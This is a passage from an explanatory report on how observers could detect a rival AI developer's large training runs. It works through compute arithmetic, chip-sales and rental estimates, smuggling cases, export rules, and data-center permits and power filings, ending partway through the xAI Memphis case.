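# Detecting a rival AI developer's large training runs from compute disclosures and physical signals

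## What an observer wants to know about a rival's training run

A training run is one continuous effort to train an AI model. Software on many specialized chips repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve that output. The largest runs take weeks or months, and the few companies that can afford them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep most of the details secret. Detecting a rival's run means working out, from public traces or from records the rival has agreed to open, whether a large run is under way, how large it is and when it began. "Large" here means near the size of the largest known runs at the time.

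The question became practical in 2026. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow progress across the whole field, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them (Fortune, 2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, publicly agreed. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the obstacle. Each laboratory might accept a slower pace if the others kept to it, but a laboratory that slows alone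 loses ground. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* adds other obstacles, including the companies' stock-market plans, President Trump's resistance and competition with China. A laboratory that could see its rivals slowing would risk less by slowing too.

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the start moved from November to January 2027, smaller internal research continues, and the company will wait longer if its safety and security work is not ready by then. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei presents such measures as experiments, not as permanent commitments. A competitor deciding whether to match the delay would want more evidence than the announcement.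 It would have to establish that no run of a certain size started in a particular six weeks, which is hard when the company's chips were also used for plenty of other work.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of data, much of it text from the internet. Each chip works through a share of the data, the chips pool the corrections they compute, the weights change slightly, and the cycle starts again. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes runs that repeat this cycle thousands or millions of times, over weeks or months, on hundreds or thousands of chips. The chips need very fast links to one another to keep pooling their results, so developers usually put them in one large data center, although a run can span several.

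Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks, such as writing code, and a scoring procedure grades the attempts. The software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference means running a trained model to produce output for customers or the company's own staff, without changing its weights.

These activities are harder to tell apart from outside than their definitions suggest. Much of RL consists of the model generating attempts, which is the same operation as inference, so a site running RL can look like one serving customers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) treated learning from vast amounts of data as the most compute-intensive part of development and RL as one of several "enhancements" that follow it. Relying on that division now would be unwise, because a developer that postpones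 pretraining can keep improving an existing model through RL, and a promise that covers only pretraining would allow this.

### Counting a run in FLOP

Analysts measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The total depends, as Sastry and colleagues explain, on such things as the number of weights, the amount of data and how many times the model goes through it. An outsider seldom knows any of these, and so counts from the hardware side instead:

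$$C = N \times p \times u \times t$$

Here *C* is the total in FLOP, *N* is the number of chips working on the run, *p* is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, *t* is the length of the run in seconds, and *u* is the utilization, or the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Utilization falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a rated peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, and assume a utilization of 40% for 90 days. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so

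$$100{,}000 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4 \times (7.776 \times 10^{6}) \approx 3.1 \times 10^{26},$$

or about 3×10^26 FLOP in round numbers. A single H100 at the same utilization would need nearly 25,000 years. That is why developers gather so many chips, and why they need so much electricity to feed them. (The link between chips and power also lets analysts go the other way, from a site's megawatts to an estimate of its chips.) With half the chips, the same run would take six months.

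The factors multiply, so their errors compound. Suppose an analyst knows the number of chips to within 20%, and estimates utilization at 30% to 50% and duration at 60 to 120 days. These are respectable estimates for an outsider, but the total ranges from 1.2×10^26 FLOP if all three are at their low ends to 6.2×10^26 if all three are at their high ends, a factor of five. If the errors are independent, they probably won't all point the same way, so the likely range is narrower, but still wide. Peak speed depends on the number format, even though the manufacturer publishes it. The H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that for 8-bit.

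While a run is in progress, an observer can estimate how much compute it has used so far, but its final size, which legal compute thresholds generally refer to, depends on the rival's internal plans. Thirty days in, the run in the example has used about 1×10^26 FLOP, and nothing in the hardware distinguishes it from a smaller run that will end tomorrow.

### Four questions of unequal difficulty

An observer wants to know whether the rival has the capacity for a large run, whether that capacity is in use, whether it is in use for training, and how large and how old the run is. The evidence gets worse from each question to the next, so it is a mistake to combine them into one, as people tend to do.

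A rival's computing capacity is relatively easy to estimate. Specialized chips in large numbers leave, in Shavit's words, "a large physical and logistical footprint", and a company would struggle to hide a big data center, its grid connection and an order for 100,000 chips. Such evidence gives an analyst an upper limit on training compute. On the assumptions above, a company with 100,000 H100s cannot do more than about 3×10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A single run may use much less, because it need not occupy all the chips.

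Power draw and waste heat can show whether a site's chips are running, but these expensive chips run nearly all the time because they earn nothing while idle. An observer should therefore expect a site to be busy whether the company is in the middle of an enormous run or has just postponed one.

Outsiders have little evidence for telling training from other work, since the same chips can do pretraining, RL and inference. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes meters inside data centers that would be used to infer the type of work from traces such as power draw, but it judges that neither these nor the other technologies for verifying AI work are mature. Even a good meter would not reveal a model's purpose. Shavit pointed out that training a model for social benefit requires the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two differ at most in the code and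 the data.

Estimates of a run's size and age have all of these problems too. The *N* in the formula is the number of chips on the run, not the number at the site, and *t* is measured from a start date that may leave no outward sign. This matters because the current proposals depend on dates. Anthropic's delay is six weeks or more. Mynavi News reports that the company is also trying out a 14-day wait between the end of a frontier model's training and the model's use in research to make the next generation more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make such a wait 60 to 90 days. An analyst who can date a run only to the nearest quarter cannot check a 14-day wait and could say little about a six-week delay.

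The kind of slowdown that the Institute for Progress favors would make the observer's job even harder. If automated AI research crossed a set risk threshold, companies would have an incentive to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers, building applications or making AI safer. A company that complied could keep the same buildings and chips and use about as much electricity as before. An observer would then learn almost nothing from capacity or activity and would need to know what the chips were doing.

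### Who is looking, and what they may see

A rival company can see the least. It can read public filings and whatever the other company publishes, and it can buy commercial satellite images. It cannot lawfully break into the other company's systems or bribe an employee for its secrets, and countries draw the line between research and trade-secret theft differently. Asking the other company directly is also legally awkward. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to halt certain work together whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, names antitrust law as an obstacle, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination will need government support. Not everyone wants that support to be an antitrust waiver. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote in a response to Amodei's essay, quoted by AP, that a small group of commercially aligned companies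 should not write the rules behind such a waiver.

An auditor sees what the contract allows, which could be nearly everything. The evaluators in Amodei's plan would have offices, badges and company laptops, and they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company trains its models the way it claims to, as he puts it in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Someone with access to the software that assigns chips to jobs could answer all four questions directly. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised this kind of access. However, thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that the laboratories have so far let evaluators in but withheld full employee-like access, because they have intellectual property to protect. A rival would receive only the auditor's conclusion, and would have to decide how far to trust an auditor invited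 by the other company.

Governments have the widest reach because they can legally require records from companies on their own territory and use intelligence agencies abroad. The Institute for Progress recommends that US agencies use intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and intelligence on the chip supply chain to find out where foreign competitors keep large quantities of chips and how they use them. It compares this to tracking fissile material in support of international nuclear inspectors. A private laboratory can learn about a competitor from this information only if the government shares it.

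### Why watch computing power at all

An observer could also watch hiring, data purchases or research papers. Sastry and colleagues set out the standard argument for concentrating on computing power, or "compute", in a 2024 paper. They reasoned that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, while chips are physical objects. They described compute as detectable, because large-scale training often takes thousands of chips in a data center with a heavy power demand, and excludable, because a supplier can keep chips from a buyer. They added that compute is quantifiable and that a few companies dominate the key steps of its supply chain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* later repeated the argument and reported that one manufacturer, TSMC, produces about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

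Detectability and the concentrated supply chain are the most useful of these properties to an outsider. Excludability helps with stopping a run but not with finding one. For whoever operates the chips, compute can be "easily measured, reported, and verified", as Sastry and colleagues write, but a rival has to estimate the number of chips, the utilization and the duration, with the errors worked out above.

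Compute is more useful than capability for a competitor to watch, because testing a model's capabilities requires access to the model, and a run occupies chips and draws power long before there is a finished model to test. It is still fair to object that people fear capability, not compute. Sastry and colleagues list better algorithms, and specialized models that are dangerous despite modest training, among the limits of their approach. According to Diario TI, Amodei would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safety improvements than cap computing power, and that may well be the better rule for a regulator.

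Shavit's 2023 paper outlined a system for monitoring compute, leaving several technical problems open. The high-level design assumes a developer that would like to break the rules, but only if it could still appear compliant. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every run, including the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that retraining from the transcript would produce the saved weights. Chip-producing countries would account for every chip so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. Random sampling would let inspectors examine relatively few chips. If a forbidden run used a tenth of the chips, and each of them held a trace of it, an inspection of 44 chips would miss the run about one time in a hundred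 (0.9^44 ≈ 0.01).

Such a system would answer most of an observer's questions, but it is not available. Shavit acknowledged that many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked the necessary security features, and that the scheme was useful only as long as the most advanced models required large-scale training. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the most optimistic experts think verification could be built into hardware in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. The Institute for Progress counts barely 50 people in the world working on technical AI verification, and most of the promising ideas do not yet have working prototypes. For now, an uninvited observer has to rely on indirect evidence, beginning with the sale and delivery of the chips.

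## Chip purchase and delivery records

No public register lists who owns how many AI chips, so analysts have to estimate ownership from records that companies keep for other reasons, mostly to inform investors. They usually start with the number of chips sold worldwide, divide them among owners, and then estimate how many of an owner's chips a particular AI developer can use, which is usually the weakest estimate.

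### From revenue to chips

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter, but not how many chips of each model it sold. Analysts can estimate that number by dividing their estimate of a model's revenue by its estimated average price. A billion dollars would buy 25,000 chips at $40,000 each and about 33,000 at $30,000, so even a modest error in the price changes the estimate considerably. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, makes such estimates for the whole industry. Its sales database, which opened in January 2026, covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and draws on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

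To add up different chips, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7 comes to about 2.3 H100e. The unit suits training better than inference. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the example of the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export limits. China probably bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e, but the H20 reads its memory so fast that it is arguably better than an H100 at inference. Since much of RL is inference, a count in H100e could badly understate how much RL a company with many H20s can do.

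The dates in these accounts are also slightly early. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that a chip maker books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. The final buyer gets the chips later. Chips that Nvidia has made but not sold are not counted.

Epoch AI partially checks its chip counts against the supply of silicon wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. It estimates that supply, allows for manufacturing delays and unsold inventory, and compares the result with what producing that many chips would have required. If the chips would have needed more memory than memory makers could have produced, the counts must be too high.

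### From the world total to one company

Nvidia's annual filing for the year to January 2026 mentions an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" that contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) identifies the company as OpenAI because OpenAI describes itself in those words. The filing confirms that OpenAI is a very large user but gives no number.

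Other filings are more useful, especially for checking how much of an announced rental deal has been delivered. In 2025 Meta agreed to pay CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, $14.2 billion for capacity through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. CoreWeave's filing for the first quarter of 2026 reported about $2 billion in revenue. Its two largest customers accounted for 45% and 20%, and no other customer for more than 10%. Epoch is almost certain that the top two were Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was therefore paying at most $800 million a year (10% of an annualized $8 billion), about a third of the full rate. Most of the announced capacity had yet to arrive, so counting all of it would have overstated Meta's total.

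Rental spending also gives a rough number of chips. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, from which Epoch infers that it was spending at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year when 2024 ended. At an estimated $1.95 per H100e-hour, and with 8,760 hours in a year, that would pay for

$$\frac{3.58 \times 10^{9}}{1.95 \times 8{,}760} \approx 210{,}000 \text{ H100e}.$$

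The price and the growth of spending within the year are both uncertain, so Epoch's 90% range runs from 145,000 to 298,000.

Export controls create further records for chips bound for China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, began reviewing license applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them (BIS, 2026). According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026), applicants have to certify that US supply is sufficient, arrange independent testing in the United States, and check their customers and any remote access. BIS can learn a lot from these applications, but a rival laboratory cannot read them.

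Press reports tend to cover orders, which are poor evidence of deliveries. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, while Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 in stock. The Institute for Progress estimates that two million H200s would provide about as much computing power as OpenAI has. Customs statistics cover actual shipments, but they usually give the value of a broad class of goods, such as servers, without the chip model or the final user. Malaysia may soon have better data. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

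### Estimates for five developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives December 2025 estimates of all the chips a developer uses for research, training and inference, whether owned or rented.

| Developer | Main evidence | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own disclosure of power capacity | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
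| Google DeepMind | Google's chips and an estimated share | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | A competitor's estimate of its power capacity | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's chips and an estimated share | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Capacity of its data centers | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

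Epoch estimated OpenAI's chip count from the 1.9 gigawatts of power that the company reported for the end of 2025, assuming that its new chips matched the mix of models Nvidia was selling at the time. This gave 1.74 million H100e, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the same methods gave 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending, which makes the close match for 2025 less reassuring.

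The Anthropic estimate is based on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. This is the best public evidence of Anthropic's capacity, but OpenAI had a motive to make itself look bigger than its rival, so Epoch widened the range of its estimate. Anthropic's reported cloud spending suggests a lower figure. It was 42% of OpenAI's in 2025, whereas Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity according to the memo. The difference may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. Epoch also estimates that Amazon had installed about 700,000 of its Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at an Indiana campus built for Anthropic. Anthropic rents other chips too, so a total above a million is plausible.

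The estimates for Google and Meta become much less certain in the last step, from the chips a company owns to the chips its AI laboratory uses. Epoch puts Google's own stock at 4.98 million H100e, and the top of the range is only 1.4 times the bottom. It then assumes that 69% of the chips were running and that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used 46% of those, which gives 1.58 million and a range nearly twice as wide in proportion. Alphabet's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud, but that half includes DeepMind's models running for business customers. For Meta, Epoch assumes that the AI laboratory gets between 33% and 80% of the running chips, a range it calls "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'". It assumes the rest go to the systems that recommend posts and advertisements.

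We can sometimes tell which of two companies ranks higher even when their ranges overlap, because the errors are partly correlated. If the world had more Nvidia chips than Epoch thinks, most owners would have more of them. The age of the figures is a bigger problem. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled during 2025, and the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as the year before. As a description of December 2026, the table would probably be wrong by more than its ranges suggest.

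Even a perfect chip count would only give an upper limit on the size of a training run. At the 40% utilization and 90-day duration assumed earlier, 1.74 million H100e could perform about 5×10^27 FLOP. But OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and Epoch estimates that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company with that much capacity could start or postpone a very large run without buying more chips.

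### Chips that are hard to place

Google designs its own TPUs and Amazon its own Trainium chips, and neither company's use of its own chips produces a public price and quantity. The nearest substitute for TPU sales data is the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google. For Trainium, analysts depend more on what Amazon chooses to announce, such as the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips it said it had deployed by early 2026. This is a large gap, since Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022 and that TPUs make up around three quarters of Google's share. Epoch AI has so far credited every TPU to Google, but it plans to revisit this rule because Broadcom intends to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

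The company that owns a chip is not always the one using it. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. SpaceX, which owns xAI's data centers, now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave. An analyst who adds a company's purchases to its rental contracts without subtracting what it rents out will count some chips twice.

Some chips have been sold but are not yet running. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were operating, assuming that installation takes three months. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of the operating H100e. A developer can rent from the remaining 12 million for a large run, and no new sale will appear in any chip maker's accounts.

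Even the chips' location is often unclear. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the data centers it had identified held 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

### Smuggled chips

All of these methods depend on the recorded buyer being the real one. Smugglers deliberately hide the real buyer, so known smuggling cases are a useful test of how far an analyst can trust sales data. Epoch's ownership figures for China exclude smuggled chips.

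Estimates of smuggled volume depend heavily on journalism. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found reports by six news outlets that added up to between tens of thousands and hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips in 2024. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* lists the reported cases individually and reaches totals of about 157,000 and 282,000 chips. Some cases concern chips diverted on their way to China and others concern chips resold inside the country, so the same chips may well be counted twice. The totals also omit any shipment that no reporter or investigator found, so they are best read as estimates of known smuggling.

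Either total is about 1% of the AI compute sold worldwide, which is less than the error in the worldwide figure, but it could be enough for a single developer to do a large training run. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s in 2024, in one of the largest known runs at the time. Even the lower total is nearly ten times as many chips, though some of the smuggled chips are older and slower, and they went to many buyers.

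The best-documented suspected case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips to rent out. US authorities began investigating it in 2024. In May 2025 Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

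Megaspeed's finances were also hard to follow. Mediafax's *Scandalul Nvidia se extinde la Alibaba și Megaspeed* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba lent money in 2024 to a Malaysian affiliate of Megaspeed, which pledged its entire business as security. The affiliate had assets of about $2.14 billion. Alibaba says its subsidiary never diverted restricted chips, and Megaspeed denies the allegations. The loan is not evidence of diversion, but an analyst who sorted chips by the buyer's address would have placed these in Southeast Asia and missed the Chinese lender. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, who used to work on export controls at the US National Security Council and doubts that the blacklisting will achieve much. He thinks BIS failed to apply the rule that extends US controls to chips made abroad.

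Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled. He called the supply chain "complicated and vast" (Los Angeles Times, *I need to be more careful*, 2026) and said he did not believe that Megaspeed had diverted chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that Nvidia was still investigating, had found no proof, and had cut off Megaspeed after being unable to carry out some inspections of shipments. Huang attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer". If Nvidia cannot track its chips after two or three resales, an outsider working from Nvidia's revenue cannot track them any better.

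### Renting in a third country

A Chinese developer can use advanced chips without smuggling them by renting them in Malaysia over the internet. Purchase and delivery records then give the chips' correct location but don't show who is using them. US rules already required a license to export advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, as BIS reminded exporters in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Renting from a local operator avoided that requirement because the operator imported the chips.

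BIS moved to close this route on November 16, 2026. Exporters will need a license to supply chips for a data center anywhere in the world that gives companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Russia, Iran and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so 12 million units equals about 760 H100s. Linked data centers count together toward the limit. Otherwise, a developer could in principle have assembled 100,000 H100s from some 130 sites, each just under the limit.

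The rule also requires data centers to check who owns their customers. Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days after the rule takes effect to obtain a license. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a license, unless the chips go to US companies that meet reporting requirements. The rule should give the US government a much better list of large Chinese tenants, though not a record of what they run.

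Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt. This could cause problems because Meta trains its own recommenders on thousands of chips of the same kind that train language models. Nvidia had set its own, looser limit earlier that month. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that the company told data center operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. A large operator could meet that requirement and still rent a Chinese developer enough chips for a substantial run.

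### Registers, spot checks and location checks

Sastry and colleagues proposed an international register of AI chips, to which makers, sellers and resellers would report transfers. With a serial number for each chip, the register would also track transfers after the first sale, which Nvidia's accounts don't cover. It would also cover TPUs and Trainium chips if the rules counted delivery to the designer's own data centers as a transfer.

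Register entries may be inaccurate, so inspectors would have to test them. They could pick serial numbers at random and ask the owner to produce the chips. If a sizable share were missing, a sample of a few dozen would usually reveal it, as in Shavit's scheme. Fair access is harder to secure, because the owner must not be able to choose the sample, move chips between sites before the visit, or refuse entry. Nvidia's trouble inspecting Megaspeed's shipments suggests that a seller without legal powers cannot count on any of these conditions.

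Remote location checks would replace some visits. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. Since the signal must travel both ways, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away, and cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore. A slow answer proves little, since networks also cause delays, and a switched-off chip does not answer. The check also depends on the key staying secret, and it would not show who is renting the chip.

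Nvidia CEO Huang told the senators that the company had introduced a technology called "Fleet Intelligence" to detect and prevent chip smuggling, and that no company could stop smuggling alone, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*.

The Chip Security Act would make location verification a condition of exporting advanced chips, and the AI Overwatch Act would give lawmakers a say over sales to China. Both bills had bipartisan support but were still before Congress at the time of the hearing. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Senator Elizabeth Warren told the committee that Huang had successfully lobbied to remove chip restrictions from the previous year's defense bill, and that she and her colleagues hoped to pass them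 this year.

Cost is the weaker of the two main objections to such measures. Keeping a serial number on file costs very little compared with the $50,000 per H100 in the reported smuggling order. Inspections in dozens of countries would cost more, and the paperwork would burden small resellers most. Secrecy is the stronger objection, because a complete register would show where each developer was expanding and how fast. Companies keep this information from competitors, and it would also interest thieves and foreign intelligence services. A government could keep the register confidential and publish only a total for each developer. Rivals would then have a better upper limit on each developer's chips than Epoch can give them, provided they trusted the government that published it.

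## Permits, grid connection requests and environmental filings

Anyone building a large data center in the United States needs official permission to disturb land, burn fuel and draw hundreds of megawatts from the grid, and many of the resulting documents are public. These documents identify a site's location, whereas sales records can show that a company bought 100,000 chips without showing where they went. The local documents seldom mention chips, but they describe buildings and power supplies, from which an analyst can estimate how many chips a site could run.

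### Who holds which document

The search usually starts from a town or county named in a news report. The next step, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is to search the local government's online permit database, partly with AI tools and partly by hand. The office to check varies by state. UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources*, the source list of a public data center tracker, points to regional air districts and the state energy commission in California, and to the state environmental agency and county land-use files in Virginia. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps a national registry of facilities with their compliance history.

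| Document | Usual holder | What it contains | Route to a power estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air permit, backup generators | State or local air regulator | Number and size of generators, address, owner | Add up the generators |
| Air permit, gas turbines | State or local air regulator | Number and type of turbines, emissions, often site plans | Add up the turbines, allow for spares |
| Water permits | State environmental agency | Land disturbed, sometimes cooling-water flow | Convert the flow into heat |
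| Building permits, land records | City or county | Number and size of buildings, landowner | Floor area, a poor guide |
| Tax-abatement agreement | City, county or development agency | Promised investment, address, owner | Divide by cost per gigawatt |
| Connection requests, utility board papers | Utility or grid operator | Megawatts requested and supplied, new substations | Direct |

Air permits are usually the most useful. Data centers keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and diesel exhaust is regulated. Suppose a permit lists 60 generators of 3 megawatts (MW) each. If they can carry the whole site, the site draws at most 180 MW. Some of that power goes to cooling and other overheads, so the analyst divides by the site's peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of total power capacity to computing equipment capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers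 (companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large data centers) and 1.4 for everyone else. The computing equipment would then draw at most 150 MW at a hyperscaler's site, or about 129 MW at another owner's.

A cooling system's water flow gives a second route. A permit document for Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, puts the nominal capacity of the cooling towers at 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, every 3 gallons per minute carry away 4,396 watts of heat, so

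$$\frac{144{,}480}{3} \times 4{,}396 \text{ W} \approx 212 \text{ MW}.$$

Nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat, so the computing equipment can draw a little less than this. Epoch separately estimated 210.5 MW from the cooling towers visible in an image.

Investment figures are harder to convert into computing capacity. *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026), from the Mississippi governor's office, announced a data center for Elon Musk's AI company in a suburb of Memphis. Epoch assumes that a gigawatt (GW) of computing equipment costs $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. On that assumption, $20 billion would pay for about 0.53 GW if it includes the servers, or about 1.7 GW if it covers only construction. The analyst has to find out which it covers, and a tax-abatement agreement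 may include that detail when a press release does not.

Floor area is an even worse guide to a data center's power draw. The Southaven building is a converted warehouse of 810,000 square feet, or about 75,000 square meters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data center in the United Arab Emirates with an announced capacity of 100 MW on 100,000 square meters. At that density, the Southaven building would draw 75 MW, a seventh of the lower estimate based on its cost.

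### When backup generators understate the load

Data center owners have traditionally bought enough generators to keep everything running through a power cut, so total generator capacity is often a fair estimate of peak load. However, Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak load, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers.

The likely reason is cost. A 1 GW site would need more than 330 generators of 3 MW each, and they would stand idle nearly all the time. That expense may be justified for a bank's servers, but a training run needs backup power less. Developers regularly save a copy of the model and can restart from the last copy, so a power cut loses them some hours of work. A site with its own gas plant or large batteries also has another way to keep running when the grid fails.

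A shortage of backup is only weak evidence that a site is meant for training, because there are other possible explanations and the owner can change the site's use without touching its generators. The sum of permitted generators can also overstate a site's capacity, since a permit may include spare units or generators for buildings that nobody has started. Epoch treats air permits as good evidence of plans and checks them against the equipment that has arrived.

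### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI's (now SpaceXAI's) sites around Memphis, Tennessee, are an unusually good test of these methods because utilities and regulators published figures and outsiders counted the machines.

xAI's first data center in Memphis, Colossus 1, occupies a former Electrolux factory. The city's utility, MLGW, at first planned to expand the factory's old substation to 50 MW, and xAI asked for another 100 MW. By January 2025 xAI had asked for 150 MW more. Fortune (2025) reported that MLGW had to arrange a new substation, paid for by xAI, to deliver even the first 150 MW, and that xAI was running temporary generators in the meantime. In May, MLGW (2025) wrote that xAI was receiving 150 MW and would probably receive the other 150 MW in the fall if the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that supplies Memphis, approved.

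These figures were accurate but limited. The Federation of American Scientists found that 8 MW came from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one, and an October image showed another substation about the same size as the new one. An analyst could reasonably have put the site's grid supply at 150 MW in spring 2025 and 300 MW once the second project was finished.

The site also drew power from gas turbines. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, the company applied in January 2025 for an air permit for 15 turbines. On April 9 the law center had the site photographed from a small plane and counted 35, none of which were in the utility's figures and 20 of which were missing from the permit application. The county health department announced a permit for the 15 turbines on July 2, and the county's air pollution board upheld it by six votes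 to one in December, according to the Tri-State Defender. The October image showed 12 turbines.

Summaries of such cases need checking too. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and exceeded them. The law center's chronology shows only an application, made in 2025, and no permit before July.

### Colossus 2 and the Mississippi border

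xAI's second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, would have looked empty to anyone relying on the utility. On July 22, 2025, MLGW (2025) stated that it supplied about 0.5 MW to the address and did not power the supercomputer. Better evidence had come from a freedom of information request that spring. The law center obtained a document that xAI's consultants had sent to the EPA to agree on how they would model air pollution, a step that often precedes a permit application. E&E News' *XAI wants to bring more gas turbines to Memphis* worked out from it that the planned capacity would take 40 to 90 turbines.

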